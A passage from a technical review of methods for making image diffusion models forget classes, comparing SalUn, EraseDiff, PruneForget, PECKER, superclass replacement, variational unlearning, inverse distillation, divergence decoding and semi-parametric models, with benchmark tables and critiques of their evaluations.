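where θᵢ* is the original value of weight i and kᵢ measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to that weight. If one weight has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1, moving the first costs a hundred times as much. Wu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, point out that someone has to compute these importances again for every model and dataset, which can take a lot of computing.

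SalUn (Fan and colleagues, 2024) decides beforehand which weights may change at all. It computes the gradient of the training loss on the forget set and keeps a mask m that is 1 for weights whose gradient is at least some threshold in size and 0 for the rest. Training then follows

θ ← θ − μ · m ⊙ ∇( R + βF )

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, R is the ordinary diffusion loss on retained pictures and β is the weight on forgetting. The target in F is the network's estimate for a different label, so a request for a church produces, for instance, a parachute. A large gradient shows that a weight matters for churches, but it may matter just as much for everything else.

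EraseDiff, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps the same kind of forget loss and changes how training balances it against R. They start from the nested problem that defines the "strongest forgetting" end of Feng and colleagues' range, the lowest retain loss among the models with the lowest possible forget loss. Wu and colleagues then turn the nesting into a constraint,

minimize R(θ) subject to G(θ) = F(θ) − F(φ) ≤ 0

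where φ is the network after K extra steps of training on the forget loss alone, starting from θ. The number G estimates how much more forgetting is still available. Each step follows Feng and colleagues' rule with δ = 2, except that ∇G takes the place of ∇F.

If F(φ) is treated as a constant, its gradient is zero, so ∇G equals ∇F. The two rules are then identical, and the K extra steps don't affect the direction. But Wu and colleagues found that more of these steps raised the FID, so their program presumably lets φ affect the gradient somehow. They take the higher FID as a sign of more thorough erasure. They also checked the forgotten class directly by measuring how uncertain a classifier was about pictures generated for that class, and this hardly changed across the settings.

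They also measured the angle between the update and each of the two gradients while a CIFAR-10 model forgot airplanes. With a plain weighted sum, the update kept switching between helping one aim and hurting the other. With EraseDiff, the update mostly aligned with both gradients.

### CIFAR-10 results for airplanes

The first test for all three methods was removing the airplane class from a label-conditioned diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues ran the three methods side by side. The first column of scores is the average probability of "airplane" that a classifier assigns to images generated with that label. Recall measures how much of the variety in the real photographs also appears in the generated images.

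| Method | Probability of "airplane" | FID, other nine classes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 9.63 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on the other nine classes | 0.96 | 8.21 | 0.77 |
| Raised loss | 0.61 | 76.73 | 0.61 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.06 | 8.19 | 0.75 |
| SalUn | 0.07 | 9.16 | 0.76 |
| EraseDiff, another label as target | 0.24 | 8.66 | 0.77 |
| EraseDiff, noise as target | 0.22 | 7.61 | 0.72 |

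EraseDiff forgot the least of the three. It had the best FID when the target was noise, but plain fine-tuning also lowered FID from 9.63 to 8.21 without forgetting anything, so the improvement probably comes from the extra training on the nine retained classes. The pictures also became less varied, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They don't report classifier accuracy on the retained classes, so it's unclear whether a request for a ship still produced a ship.

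EraseDiff had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 12.7 minutes compared with 28.2 for SalUn and 140 for Selective Amnesia. Those times exclude first computing importances or masks, which EraseDiff doesn't need.

The gap in forgetting disappeared on Stable Diffusion, where Wu and colleagues removed the ten Imagenette classes one at a time. When the target was church, the classifier labeled none of EraseDiff's images as churches, compared with 0.4% of SalUn's and 1.4% of ESD's. FID on the remaining classes was 0.83 for EraseDiff, 0.90 for SalUn and 1.91 for ESD. Averaged over all ten targets, FID was 1.11 for EraseDiff and 1.22 for SalUn, but each had the lower FID for five targets. Without tench, the averages were 1.09 for EraseDiff and 1.08 for SalUn.

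When EraseDiff replaced "tench" with another class chosen at random, it got a perfect score because the classifier recognized none of the pictures generated for "tench" as a tench, but some still looked rather like one. Choosing a very different class, such as dog, appeared to help.

### PruneForget and PECKER

The newer methods keep SalUn's idea of picking out the weights that matter for the forgotten class. PruneForget, from September 2026, removes some of them altogether. Tai and colleagues combine unlearning with pruning, the removal of whole channels to make a network smaller and faster. For each group of connected weights they compute

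S = √( ‖forget gradient‖² / ‖retain gradient‖² )

so a group scores high if it matters more for the forgotten class than for the rest. For a generator, the forget gradient comes from a loss with random noise as the target. They divide the group's ordinary importance by 1 + S / (median S) and prune the groups with the lowest results.

Suppose one group has an importance of 8 and S = 3, another has an importance of 4 and S = 0.5, and the median is 1. The adjusted importances are 8/4 = 2 and 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7, so the first group goes first, although it matters twice as much to the network as a whole. This corrects for the weights that matter to every class, which SalUn's mask lets through. The correction may help only a little, though. In a test on an image classifier that had to forget half its training images, the average gap from the retrained model was 0.07 points with the forget gradient alone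 and 0.06 with the ratio.

After pruning, Tai and colleagues fine-tune the network on retained images. For part of that time they also raise the loss on the forget set, stopping once the error on those images passes a limit. Without the limit, the FID gap from the retrained model grew from 0.13 to 6.64 when the forgotten class was cat, and from 0.04 to 8.41 when it was horse.

They tested two generators, both with 30% of each layer's channels removed. One is a CIFAR-10 model of the kind that Ho and colleagues introduced. The other is DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each score is an average over five classes, forgotten one at a time:

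| Procedure | CIFAR-10, forgotten-class rate | CIFAR-10, retained FID | ImageNet, forgotten-class rate | ImageNet, retained FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain, then prune | 1.6% | 16.7 | not run | not run |
| Prune only | 2.1% | 17.0 | 95.6% | 12.7 |
| Unlearn with SFRon, then prune | 2.2% | 17.0 | 93.4% | 12.8 |
| Prune, then unlearn with SFRon | 2.0% | 16.9 | 0% | 118.2 |
| PruneForget | 1.7% | 16.9 | 0% | 13.5 |

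SFRon is an unlearning method from 2024. On CIFAR-10, all the procedures are within about half a point of the retrained model, including pruning with no unlearning step. This is probably because the fine-tuning after pruning lasts 100,000 steps and seems to leave out the forgotten class. A small network apparently forgets a class after that many steps without training examples of it. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether PruneForget's scores and masks help.

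The methods differ much more clearly on ImageNet. Pruning alone left the target class almost intact after 30,000 steps of fine-tuning. Unlearning before pruning did no better, so the later fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning. Only PruneForget removed the class and kept FID near its starting value.

PruneForget has no retrained ImageNet model for comparison, which matters because its two generators behave differently when asked for the forgotten class. The CIFAR-10 generator produces an ambiguous object or something from another class, as the retrained CIFAR-10 model does. The ImageNet generator produces pure noise, which a retrained model probably wouldn't produce.

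The retained FID on ImageNet is computed from 10,000 images drawn at random from the other classes, or about ten per class. Golden retriever was one of the forgotten classes, and if the model had also lost the ability to generate Labrador retrievers, about ten bad images would barely change the score. Tai and colleagues don't report classifier accuracy on the retained classes for either generator.

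PECKER, published in April 2026, applies a mask like SalUn's to a generator that produces a picture in one step. Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PECKER*, built it on an earlier method, Score Forgetting Distillation, that trains on the generator's own pictures. It works with three networks:

1. The original diffusion model stays fixed.
2. The one-step generator, which starts as a copy of the original, makes pictures for each label.
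3. A helper network learns to remove noise from those pictures, so its estimates describe what the generator currently draws.

For a retained label, training adjusts the generator until the helper's estimates match the original model's estimates for the same label. For the forgotten label, training matches them to the original model's estimates for a *cover class*. If "airplane" is the forgotten label and "automobile" is the cover class, the generator's pictures for "airplane" should follow the same distribution as the original model's pictures for "automobile" once the estimates match. The mask restricts updates for the forgotten label to the weights with large forget gradients, while updates for retained labels can change any weight.

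With airplane as the forgotten class on CIFAR-10, PECKER had a forgotten-class rate of 1.2% and a retained FID of 5.8. The earlier method, which has no mask, had a rate of 6.3% and an FID of 5.7. The mask seems to have improved forgetting while barely raising the FID, and the forgetting score was also steadier during training. The low FID comes from the distillation that both methods use.

PECKER loses its advantage over older methods on STL-10, which also has ten classes but larger images. It scored 0.5% with an FID of 19.5, while Selective Amnesia scored 0% with an FID of 14.4. Retained-class accuracy is again missing.

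Ma and colleagues also list a retrained model, but it is a poor reference for judging PECKER. Its FID on CIFAR-10 is 303, and its inception score is 1.58, close to the minimum of 1. Retrained CIFAR-10 generators had an FID of about 12 in Patel and Qiu's tests and about 17 in those of Tai and colleagues, so something must have gone wrong in Ma and colleagues' retraining or scoring.

None of these experiments removed a large set of classes from a generator. Wu and colleagues, Tai and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues each removed one class at a time, and PruneForget's test with five classes used an image classifier. Merchant and Levy's split of the dog breeds is the closest match, among generators that take a label, to the 50 scene classes of the Places-365 test. Results for one class may not hold for fifty, because forgetting fifty labels would probably put many more weights inside the mask,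 and more of those weights would also serve retained classes.

### Replacing a church with a building

Text-prompted generators need a suitable output when a prompt names a forgotten class. With SalUn, a prompt for a church can produce a parachute, which is unrelated to the request, and noise isn't useful either. In *Sculpting Memory*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose a broader class to replace each forgotten one. For example, tench becomes fish, church becomes building and garbage truck becomes vehicle.

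Their loss for Stable Diffusion has two parts that concern the current class:

unlearn = E ‖ f(yₜ, building) − f(yₜ, church) ‖²

align = E ‖ ε − f(yₜ, building) ‖²

The first part of the loss uses pictures of churches and makes the responses to the two prompts more alike. Both responses come from the network being trained, so it could also reduce this part of the loss by drawing a church whenever it is asked for a building. The second part, the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures of buildings, prevents this by keeping the meaning of "building" from changing.

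The method is limited, however, because a church is itself a building. If a tenth of the pictures for "building" show churches, a model that has learned the replacement perfectly will still draw a church for a tenth of the requests for a church. Li, Xiao and colleagues say that they want fish that are not tench, but nothing in the printed losses excludes the forgotten class from the broader one. This hardly matters for tench, since there are thousands of kinds of fish. But for a gas pump, which they replace with "fuel equipment", the broader class may consist largely of gas pumps.

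An operator who wants a strict ban could use a sibling class, such as barn, in place of the superclass. The generated images would follow the prompt less closely, but fewer would contain churches.

### Forgetting classes one after another

Requests to remove classes can arrive over months, so an operator may have to unlearn a model that has already been through unlearning. Later training can then bring an earlier class back. Li, Xiao and colleagues add a third loss to prevent this. They keep a copy of the network from the end of the previous round and train the new one to agree with it:

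keep = E ‖ f_previous(yₜ, building) − f(yₜ, building) ‖²

The total loss is unlearn + 0.25 · align + 0.25 · keep. As printed, the keep term compares the two networks on the broader prompt and not on the prompts forgotten earlier, so it protects those only indirectly. Comparing the networks on "tench" itself, after tench has become fish, would be more direct. Still, Li, Xiao and colleagues report that removing the keep term makes it hard for the model to forget one class after another.

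They also use a mask limited to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. Only half of those weights can be updated at any one time. Every 100 steps, the method drops some weights from the mask and adds others with large accumulated gradients. After ten classes, the forgotten-class rate was 17.5% with a fixed mask and 8.4% with the changing one. Tai and colleagues found the opposite in their classifier test, where scores computed once worked better than scores updated during training. That test used a single forget set throughout, whereas here the weights that matter change with every new class.

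The experiments used Imagenette and removed three, six or all ten of its classes. The table covers the six-class and ten-class runs, which both removed church. SPM and MACE are designed to remove several concepts, and ESD-x is a version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers. "Retained" is the classifier's accuracy on the four classes that the six-class run kept.

| Method | Church, six classes | Average, six classes | Retained, six classes | Church, ten classes | Average, ten classes |
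|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superclass replacement | 5% | 14.0% | 91% | 17% | 8.4% |
| SalUn | 1% | 27.8% | 79% | 1% | 22.6% |
| ESD-x | 1% | 34.3% | 59% | 65% | 29.7% |
| SPM | 45% | 55.0% | 96% | 77% | 52.9% |
| MACE | 71% | 80.8% | 97% | 79% | 73.2% |

Superclass replacement has the lowest average in both runs, and it preserves the retained classes far better than SalUn or ESD-x. SPM and MACE preserve them better still, but mainly because they forget so little. With three classes removed by superclass replacement, accuracy was 9.3% on the forgotten classes and 90.0% on the seven others, including church. The comparison omits the original model's accuracy on those seven classes, so it is unclear how much of the 10% shortfall was caused by unlearning.

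The ten-class run has no retained score because no Imagenette classes are left to retain. In that run, a different version of ESD, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, brought every class to 0%, but its pictures became meaningless backgrounds. Applying the changing mask to the whole U-Net similarly lowered the forgotten-class rate to 0.1%, but the CLIP score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 26.4 to 19.9.

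The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches the prompt that produced it, and here the prompts name the forgotten classes. A model that still draws a church for "church" therefore gets a high score, which is why FMN, which left an average rate of 78.9%, also has the best CLIP score, 29.9. The score can reveal static or empty backgrounds, but above some level it rises when a model fails to forget.

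Church did better under SalUn than under superclass replacement, as expected from the overlap between church and building. The other classes don't follow a clear pattern. Under superclass replacement, the rate for gas pumps was 6% with three classes removed, 40% with six and 5% with ten. For garbage trucks, it was 21%, 11% and 41%. These swings suggest that the order of removal, or chance, matters as much as the choice of replacement. The experiment would need repeated runs in different orders to separate these effects.

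SalUn's average in the ten-class run depends heavily on tench, which the classifier still recognized in 92% of the pictures, compared with 1% in the six-class run. If the researchers removed the classes in the order they list them, tench was removed first and reappeared during the nine later rounds. The third loss is meant to prevent this, and superclass replacement left tench at 1%.

### One-step generators

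Ordinary generation feeds a partly formed picture back into the network at every step, so the network can still recognize the class from image content even if the user supplies only a prompt. SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, can produce a picture in one pass from a prompt and random noise, with no partly formed church to recognize. The noise still matters, because the same unlearned model may draw a church from one noise sample and something else from another.

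Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, published in November, use this weakness during training. They alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the network and the prompt "church" fixed, and adjust the static by gradient ascent so that the picture scores higher on a set of reward models. These measure how well the picture fits the prompt and how much people would like it. A further term keeps the static close to ordinary Gaussian noise.
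2. Hold the best static fixed, and take one step of an existing unlearning method on the picture it produces.

The first step finds cases where the generator still produces the class, and the second trains on those instead of random ones. The search doesn't change the unlearning method's loss, so the researchers could add it to five existing methods and compare each with its standard version.

In the object test, the ten Imagenette classes were removed from SD-Turbo one at a time. The "retained" columns give the classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes.

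| Method | Church, forgotten-class rate | Church, retained | Average, forgotten-class rate | Average, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SD-Turbo | 68.0% | 85.9% | 83.18% | 84.6% |
| AGE | 3.8% | 85.1% | 0.40% | 82.2% |
| EAP | 0.6% | 85.8% | 0.38% | 83.4% |
| ESD | 2.2% | 84.9% | 0.24% | 80.2% |
| ESD with noise search | 2.2% | 86.9% | 0.22% | 83.5% |
| RECELER | 0.2% | 84.6% | 0.02% | 76.8% |
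| ACE | 2.6% | 87.8% | 0.26% | 84.5% |
| ACE with noise search | 2.6% | 89.3% | 0.26% | 85.2% |

ACE with the noise search is probably the best method overall, with an average forgotten-class rate of 0.26% and no measurable loss on the retained classes. Standard ACE has the same forgotten-class rate, so the search didn't improve forgetting by that measure. RECELER forgets even more completely, but it lowers accuracy on the retained classes by almost eight points. The loss depends on which class is removed. Removing church barely affected the other classes, while removing garbage truck cut their accuracy from 83.9% to 53.9%.

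ACE's 0.26% comes entirely from church, which had a rate of 2.6%, while the other nine classes were all at zero. Church was also the hardest class for AGE, ESD and RECELER, even though SD-Turbo generated a recognizable church only 68% of the time before unlearning. This is possibly because a church is more like a scene than the other classes are. A picture of an old town square can pass for a church without containing any single object that could be removed, whereas a picture without a golf ball clearly doesn't show one. If so, scene classes would be harder to forget than the objects in most of these tests.

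At the other extreme, the classifier recognized cassette players in only 5.6% of the original model's pictures, so a rate of zero after unlearning is a very small reduction for that class.

Small differences in the retained column are also weak evidence. The original model's two averages are 83.2% and 84.6%, but they would be equal if they came from the same pictures, since every class is left out equally often. A difference of about a point between methods could therefore come from the choice of pictures. The gain from adding the search to ACE is that small, but the gain for ESD is larger.

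Komaei Koma and colleagues report that the search improved object forgetting by 15% on average. This figure is relative, and the rates were already close to zero. The largest absolute change, for EAP, was from 0.38% to 0.20%. For church alone, EAP got worse, from 0.6% to 2.0%.

Nothing else in Imagenette looks much like a church, so the retained scores can't show damage to mosques, palaces or castles.

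The search made a much larger difference to explicit content, which the standard methods had removed less thoroughly. With 20 starting noise samples for each of 200 prompts, a detector flagged 675 of 4,000 pictures from standard RECELER and 65 after training with the search. Which version appears to remove more can depend on the number of noise samples. For EAP, training with the search raised the number of flagged pictures from 12 to 14 with one sample per prompt, but lowered it from 297 to 168 with 20.

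The researchers then ran the search against the finished models to see whether well-chosen static could bring the content back. It raised the detector's average probability of explicit content from 0.07 to 0.43 for standard ACE, and from 0.06 to 0.16 for ACE trained with the search. They ran this attack only for explicit content, so the 2.6% for church was measured with ordinary static, and a search might produce more churches.

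## Forgetting without retained images or without changing the weights

Nearly all the methods so far retrain at least part of the network, and most of them use images of the classes to keep. But those images may no longer be available, with no proxy retain set to replace them, or removal requests may arrive too often to retrain each time. Variational diffusion unlearning and inverse distillation train only on the images to be forgotten. Divergence decoding and semi-parametric models leave the weights unchanged and alter the generation process instead.

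### Variational diffusion unlearning

Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, raise the loss on the forgotten class but limit the damage by penalizing changes to the weights. They start from Bayes' rule. If P(θ | data) measures how plausible the weights θ are given some training data, then

P(θ | retained) ∝ P(θ | all) / P(forgotten | θ)

If two sets of weights are equally plausible given all the data, but one makes the forgotten images ten times as likely as the other does, then that set is only a tenth as plausible as the other given the retained data alone. An operator can therefore search for the weights of a retrained model without any retained images, provided that P(θ | all) summarizes what the network learned from those images.

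For this summary, Panda and colleagues use a separate bell curve for each weight, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The loss is

−(1 − κ) · E[ wₜ ‖f(yₜ, t) − ε‖² ] + κ · Σᵢ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

The average is taken over forget images only, wₜ is a fixed weight for each denoising step, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The first part raises the diffusion loss on the forgotten class, and the second pulls every weight back toward its mean. The penalty has the same form as Selective Amnesia's, but μᵢ and σᵢ come from several saved copies of the model. A weight therefore counts as important if it hardly differs between those copies.

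For handwritten digits, Panda and colleagues trained five models from scratch to get these copies. This takes a lot of compute, and averaging the models may not produce a working network, because two networks can do the same job with their internal features in a different order. Copies saved near the end of a single training run avoid both problems, and they gave only slightly worse results.

The derivation also has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. The loss replaces the log-likelihood of the forget images with a lower bound, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the log-likelihood.

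The tests used diffusion models that take no class label. The table gives the percentage drop in the number of generated images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, followed by the FID on the remaining classes.

| Forgotten class | Variational unlearning | SalUn, forget images only | Fine-tuning on retained images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile (CIFAR-10) | 61% / 30.9 | 12% / 66.5 | 88% / 9.0 |
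| Ship (CIFAR-10) | 72% / 24.5 | 55% / 75.5 | 93% / 10.7 |
| Butcher shop (tinyImageNet) | 67% / 24.2 | 3% / 33.5 | 83% / 16.8 |

The original models had an FID of 8.0 on CIFAR-10 and 18.9 on tinyImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with small pictures. Variational unlearning forgets a class only partially. If automobiles made up a tenth of the original model's pictures, they still make up about 4% after unlearning, and the other classes look clearly worse. The method easily beats SalUn, but SalUn had to run without the retained images it was designed to use.

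One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on retained images did better overall than any of the unlearning methods, and Panda and colleagues conclude that their method is useful only when those images are unavailable. Fine-tuning failed completely in Wu and colleagues' airplane test because their generator took a class label as input, and training on the other nine labels did not change its response to "airplane". A generator without labels produces every image by the same process, so more training on retained images makes it generate the forgotten class less often.

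The loss has no natural stopping point. Over five passes on the digit 1, the drop rose from 75% to 100%, but FID rose from 14 to 219. An operator without retained images can't compute that FID, so it would be hard to know when to stop.

It is also unclear how much the penalty helps. When ships were the class to forget, a small penalty cut FID from 45.7 to 24.5 with about the same amount of forgetting. For butcher shops, it lowered FID from 25.7 to 24.2, and for the digit 1 it made FID slightly worse. Some of the protection probably comes from stopping after a few passes at a low learning rate.

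### Inverse distillation

Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, avoid raising any loss on the forget images. They train a new generator, which makes a picture in one step, from the original model and the forget images. The original model's training data was a mixture,

p_original = π · p_forget + (1 − π) · p_retain

where π is the forgotten share. Leonov and colleagues build a second mixture from the forget images and the new generator's pictures,

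p_mix = ρ · p_forget + (1 − ρ) · p_generator

and train the generator until the two mixtures match. If ρ equals π, they match only when the generator produces exactly the retained distribution.

Suppose automobiles and trucks make up 20% of the training data, and ρ is 0.2. If the new generator also produces them in 20% of its images, their share of the second mixture is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 36%, which is too high. Their share falls to 20% only if the generator stops producing them.

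Nobody can compare the two mixtures directly, so a helper network does part of the work:

1. The generator draws a batch of pictures from random noise.
2. The helper trains on these pictures and on forget images, with weights 1 − ρ and ρ.
3. The generator's weights change so that the helper's estimates f_mix move closer to the original model's estimates f_original.

With a fully trained helper, the loss is

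E ‖ f_original(yₜ, t) − f_mix(yₜ, t) ‖²

averaged over noisy pictures from the second mixture. The computer program minimizes a modified version that works better in practice.

Leonov and colleagues tried two kinds of original model, a diffusion model and a *flow-matching* model, which learns the direction to move a noisy picture toward a clean one. Each run removed two classes together. The middle columns give each class's share of 50,000 generated pictures, and the last column gives the FID of a one-step generator distilled from a retrained model.

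| Original model | Digits 3 / 7 | Automobile / truck | Retained FID, CIFAR-10 | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 0.16% / 0.16% | 0.56% / 0.39% | 5.81 | 5.12 |
| Diffusion | 0.63% / 0.32% | 1.11% / 1.25% | 3.15 | 2.82 |

The highest rates for a single class are 0.56% and 1.25%, and automobiles and trucks together still make up 0.95% and 2.36% of the images. The original models generated each of these two classes 10% to 13% of the time, so the method removed roughly nine-tenths or more of such images. Some of the remainder may be classifier error, since the CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels about 6% of real test images, but the paper gives no forgotten-class rate for the retrained models. When only one class was removed per run, the worst result was 1.51%, for cats with flow matching.

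The theory fits the diffusion version better. Diffusion worked well with ρ at 0.2, the true share of forget images, but flow matching at 0.2 still produced automobiles or trucks in 6.4% of pictures. The flow-matching scores in the table come from ρ = 0.4 for digits and 0.6 for CIFAR-10. At 0.6, forget images alone make up three times their proper share of the mixture, so no generator could make the mixtures match, and the theorem no longer applies.

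Setting ρ too high also causes damage. When the flow-matching version was trained to forget the digits 3 and 7, a ρ of 0.6 removed them completely, but 2, 5 and 8 disappeared too. On CIFAR-10 with a ρ of 0.9, flow-matching training diverged, and the diffusion version generated automobiles and trucks almost as often as before. Forgetting could also reverse during long flow-matching runs, usually after about 20,000 updates.

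Leonov and colleagues did not use retained images in the training loss, but they did use them to compute the FIDs that guided their choice of ρ and when to stop training. They suggest that an operator without such images could sort images generated by the original model, either with a classifier or by hand. This step would be hard to skip when the settings are as sensitive as they are for flow matching.

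### Divergence decoding

Merchant and Levy's method, divergence decoding, leaves the original model unchanged and corrects its output during generation. They developed it for language models and tested it on one image generator, a transformer that generates an image as a sequence of codes, each representing a small piece of the image. A separate decoder turns the codes into pixels.

The method needs two auxiliary models. One, p, trains on the forget set, and the other, q, trains on the retain set. At each position, the original model P gives every possible next code a probability, and the method changes it to

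P̂(code) ∝ P(code) · [ q(code) / p(code) ]^α

The correction makes codes that p favors less likely and codes that q favors more likely. The number α sets its strength.

In this invented example, the generator is drawing a beagle and has three codes to choose from:

| Next code | P | p | q | q / p | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle's ear | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
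| Grass | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Terrier's ear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

For the beagle's ear with α = 1, the product is 0.5 · 1/3 ≈ 0.17. The three products add up to about 1.07, and dividing by this sum gives 0.16. At α = 2, the beagle's ear almost disappears, but grass also falls from 0.4 to 0.14, even though the auxiliary models agree about it. Strong steering can therefore distort parts of a picture unrelated to the forgotten class.

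In the dog-breed test, a multimodal language model judged whether each picture showed the requested breed. The score is its average probability of answering "yes". Other models compared the steered pictures with ordinary ones, and a preference of 50% means no loss of quality. The preferences below come from one judge, and two others gave similar figures.

| α | Score, forgotten breeds | Preferred, forgotten breeds | Preferred, retained breeds | FID, forgotten / retained |
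|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97% | – | – | 18.0 / 18.2 |
| 1 | 20% | 38% | 52% | 24.1 / 19.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 37% | 49% | 28.7 / 20.5 |
| 5 | 1% | 31% | 52% | 31.6 / 22.8 |

At α = 1, the score for forgotten breeds fell from 97% to 20%, while the score for retained breeds stayed at 96%, which is precise forgetting for such similar classes. Picture quality dropped mainly for the forgotten breeds, where judges preferred the steered picture only 38% of the time. For the retained breeds, judges saw no clear difference, but FID rose by 5% at α = 1 and by 25% at α = 5. Judges comparing one pair of pictures at a time can't see a loss of variety, which FID would detect, so steering may harm the retained breeds more than the judges' preferences indicate.

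Merchant and Levy propose generating another image when one is poor. They estimate that with α = 5, it would take two attempts on average to get an image without the breed that is at least as good as an ordinary one. With a preference of 31%, it would take about three.

They also tried forbidding the k codes with the largest divergence outright. This required k = 250 to reach a score of 20%, and judges then preferred the steered pictures of forgotten breeds only 20% of the time, so the gradual correction is better here.

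The savings from small auxiliary models don't apply to the image test. For text, two auxiliary models with a billion parameters each add about 20% to the computation of a ten-billion-parameter model. For images, both auxiliary models were fine-tuned copies of the full transformer, so choosing the codes took about three times the computation. The method also needs retained images to train q.

### Semi-parametric models

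Zheng, Tai and Yeh (2026), in *Designing to Forget*, build a network from the start so that a class is easy to remove. Their model is for simple classifiers what a card index is for memory: the network looks things up in a stored set of training examples each time it runs. If T is the stored set, U is the part to forget and x is the input, removal means replacing

G(x, T) with G(x, T \ U)

where T \ U is the stored set without U, and the weights of G stay the same.

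The image generator is a U-Net with a different middle. Its encoder turns both the noisy picture and the stored images of the requested class into patches of numbers. For each patch z of the noisy picture, the new middle layer computes

new z = Σⱼ aⱼ · W sⱼ

where sⱼ is a stored patch, W is a learned matrix, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for stored patches that suit z. The decoder continues from there.

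The network could learn to ignore the stored images and rely on the class label. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues shuffle the labels at every training step, so that "class 3" may mean cats at one step and ships at the next. Without shuffling, a classifier still recognized dogs in 84% of the pictures generated after the model was supposed to have forgotten dogs. Shuffling solved this but made the pictures worse, raising FID on the retained classes from 4.4–4.7 to 6.6–7.8.

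Zheng and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes one at a time and compared each result with a semi-parametric model retrained without that class. The forgotten-class rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the retained FIDs by 0.08 to 0.50. They also measured the FID between the two models' images, a stricter comparison that most papers omit, and found values of 1.8 to 2.0. For SalUn on an ordinary diffusion model, the FID against that model's own retrained version was 3.6 to 6.9.

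The classifiers differed from their retrained versions more than accuracy alone would suggest. After forgetting one ImageNet class, the semi-parametric classifier and its retrained version both had a test accuracy of 67.1%, but they disagreed on 14.6% of the test images. SalUn disagreed with its retrained version on 25.7%. Two models trained on the same data would also disagree on some images, but the paper doesn't measure how many.

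To make the model forget cats, Zheng and colleagues give it stored images of another class, such as airplanes, whenever someone requests a cat. The retrained model presumably gets the same substitutes, so the gap between the two models is small because both draw airplanes. This shows that the generator follows its stored images, but not that its weights have lost what they learned from cats. A better test would be to give both models cat photographs and compare the results. If the retrained model drew cats just as well, the class would depend on the stored images and not on the weights.

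### Storage, cost and restoring a class

The next table compares the four methods as the researchers ran them on images.

| Method | What the operator must store | Cost of removal | Cost of generation | Easiest way to restore the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational unlearning | forget images and several old copies of the model, until removal is finished | about 14 minutes on CIFAR-10, plus any extra training for the copies | unchanged | load an old copy |
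| Inverse distillation | forget images and the original model, until removal is finished | training a new generator, on up to 100 million pictures for the diffusion version | one step, compared with 18 for the original diffusion model | use the original model |
| Divergence decoding | the original model and both auxiliary models, permanently | ten passes of fine-tuning for each auxiliary model | about three times the computation | switch off the auxiliary models |
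| Semi-parametric model | the network and the stored images, permanently | less than a second | 52 seconds per 1,000 pictures with 10 stored images, 1,486 with 1,024 | supply images of the class |

Inverse distillation requires a lot of training for an unlearning method. The original diffusion model for CIFAR-10 trained on 200 million images, and its replacement can train on up to 100 million. An operator who wanted a fast one-step generator would need much of this training anyway.

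Semi-parametric models take longer to generate images but offer little improvement in quality. An ordinary diffusion model took 42 seconds per 1,000 pictures and had an FID of 7.28. With 20 stored images, the semi-parametric model took 63 seconds and had an FID of 7.30. With 1,024 stored images, its FID improved only to 7.04.

Anyone who holds the files can restore the class immediately, because divergence decoding leaves the original model intact. The method therefore suits a service that shows users only finished pictures, but not a model that people download. Merchant and Levy also trained a single language model to imitate the steered one, which removes the need for auxiliary models but changes the weights. They didn't try this with images.

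A semi-parametric generator has a similar weakness. Someone with the network and a few photographs of cats could add them to the stored set, and the network would probably generate cats again, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. This kind of generator also conflicts with data-retention rules, since the operator has to keep images of every remaining class for as long as the model is in use.

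With variational unlearning and inverse distillation, the operator can delete the old models after removing the class. Restoring the class from the remaining weights would then take further training or an attack, and neither paper reports testing this. Either approach might work, because variational unlearning penalizes moving the weights far from their old values, and inverse distillation starts the new generator from the original model, which can still draw the class.

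### Scenes and image-to-image models

None of the four papers tests an image-to-image model. The class closest to a scene is the butcher shop in Panda and colleagues' tinyImageNet experiment, where the number of butcher shops in 64×64-pixel images fell by two-thirds. The other image tests used digits, small photographs of objects and animals, dog breeds, faces, and objects or styles in Stable Diffusion.

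Variational unlearning would be the easiest method to try on Palette, because it needs only the ordinary diffusion loss, images of the scenes to forget and a few saved copies of the model. Inverse distillation would lose its main advantage, which is that it needs no retained images. Its generator makes pictures of retained scenes from random noise, but Palette also needs the part of the image around the hole it fills, so the operator would have to find cropped photographs of scenes to keep.

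For divergence decoding, the natural counterpart is to fine-tune two copies of Palette and change the noise estimate at every step to

f + α · (f_q − f_p)

This would only approximate the formula for codes, because multiplying the distributions of finished pictures and then adding noise doesn't give the same result as adding noise first. It would also have to run all three networks at every denoising step.

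A semi-parametric version of Palette would need another way to choose its stored images, since there is no class label to look up. It could search for photographs with similar surroundings. If the lighthouse photographs were deleted, a search based on a photograph of a coast might retrieve cliffs and harbors, and the model might fill the hole with a headland, which would meet the retraining standard. But the rest of the U-Net would still have learned from lighthouses, and the skip connections would carry the edges of the scene past the new middle layer, so deleting the stored photographs might not be enough.

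## What remains in the model after a class is forgotten

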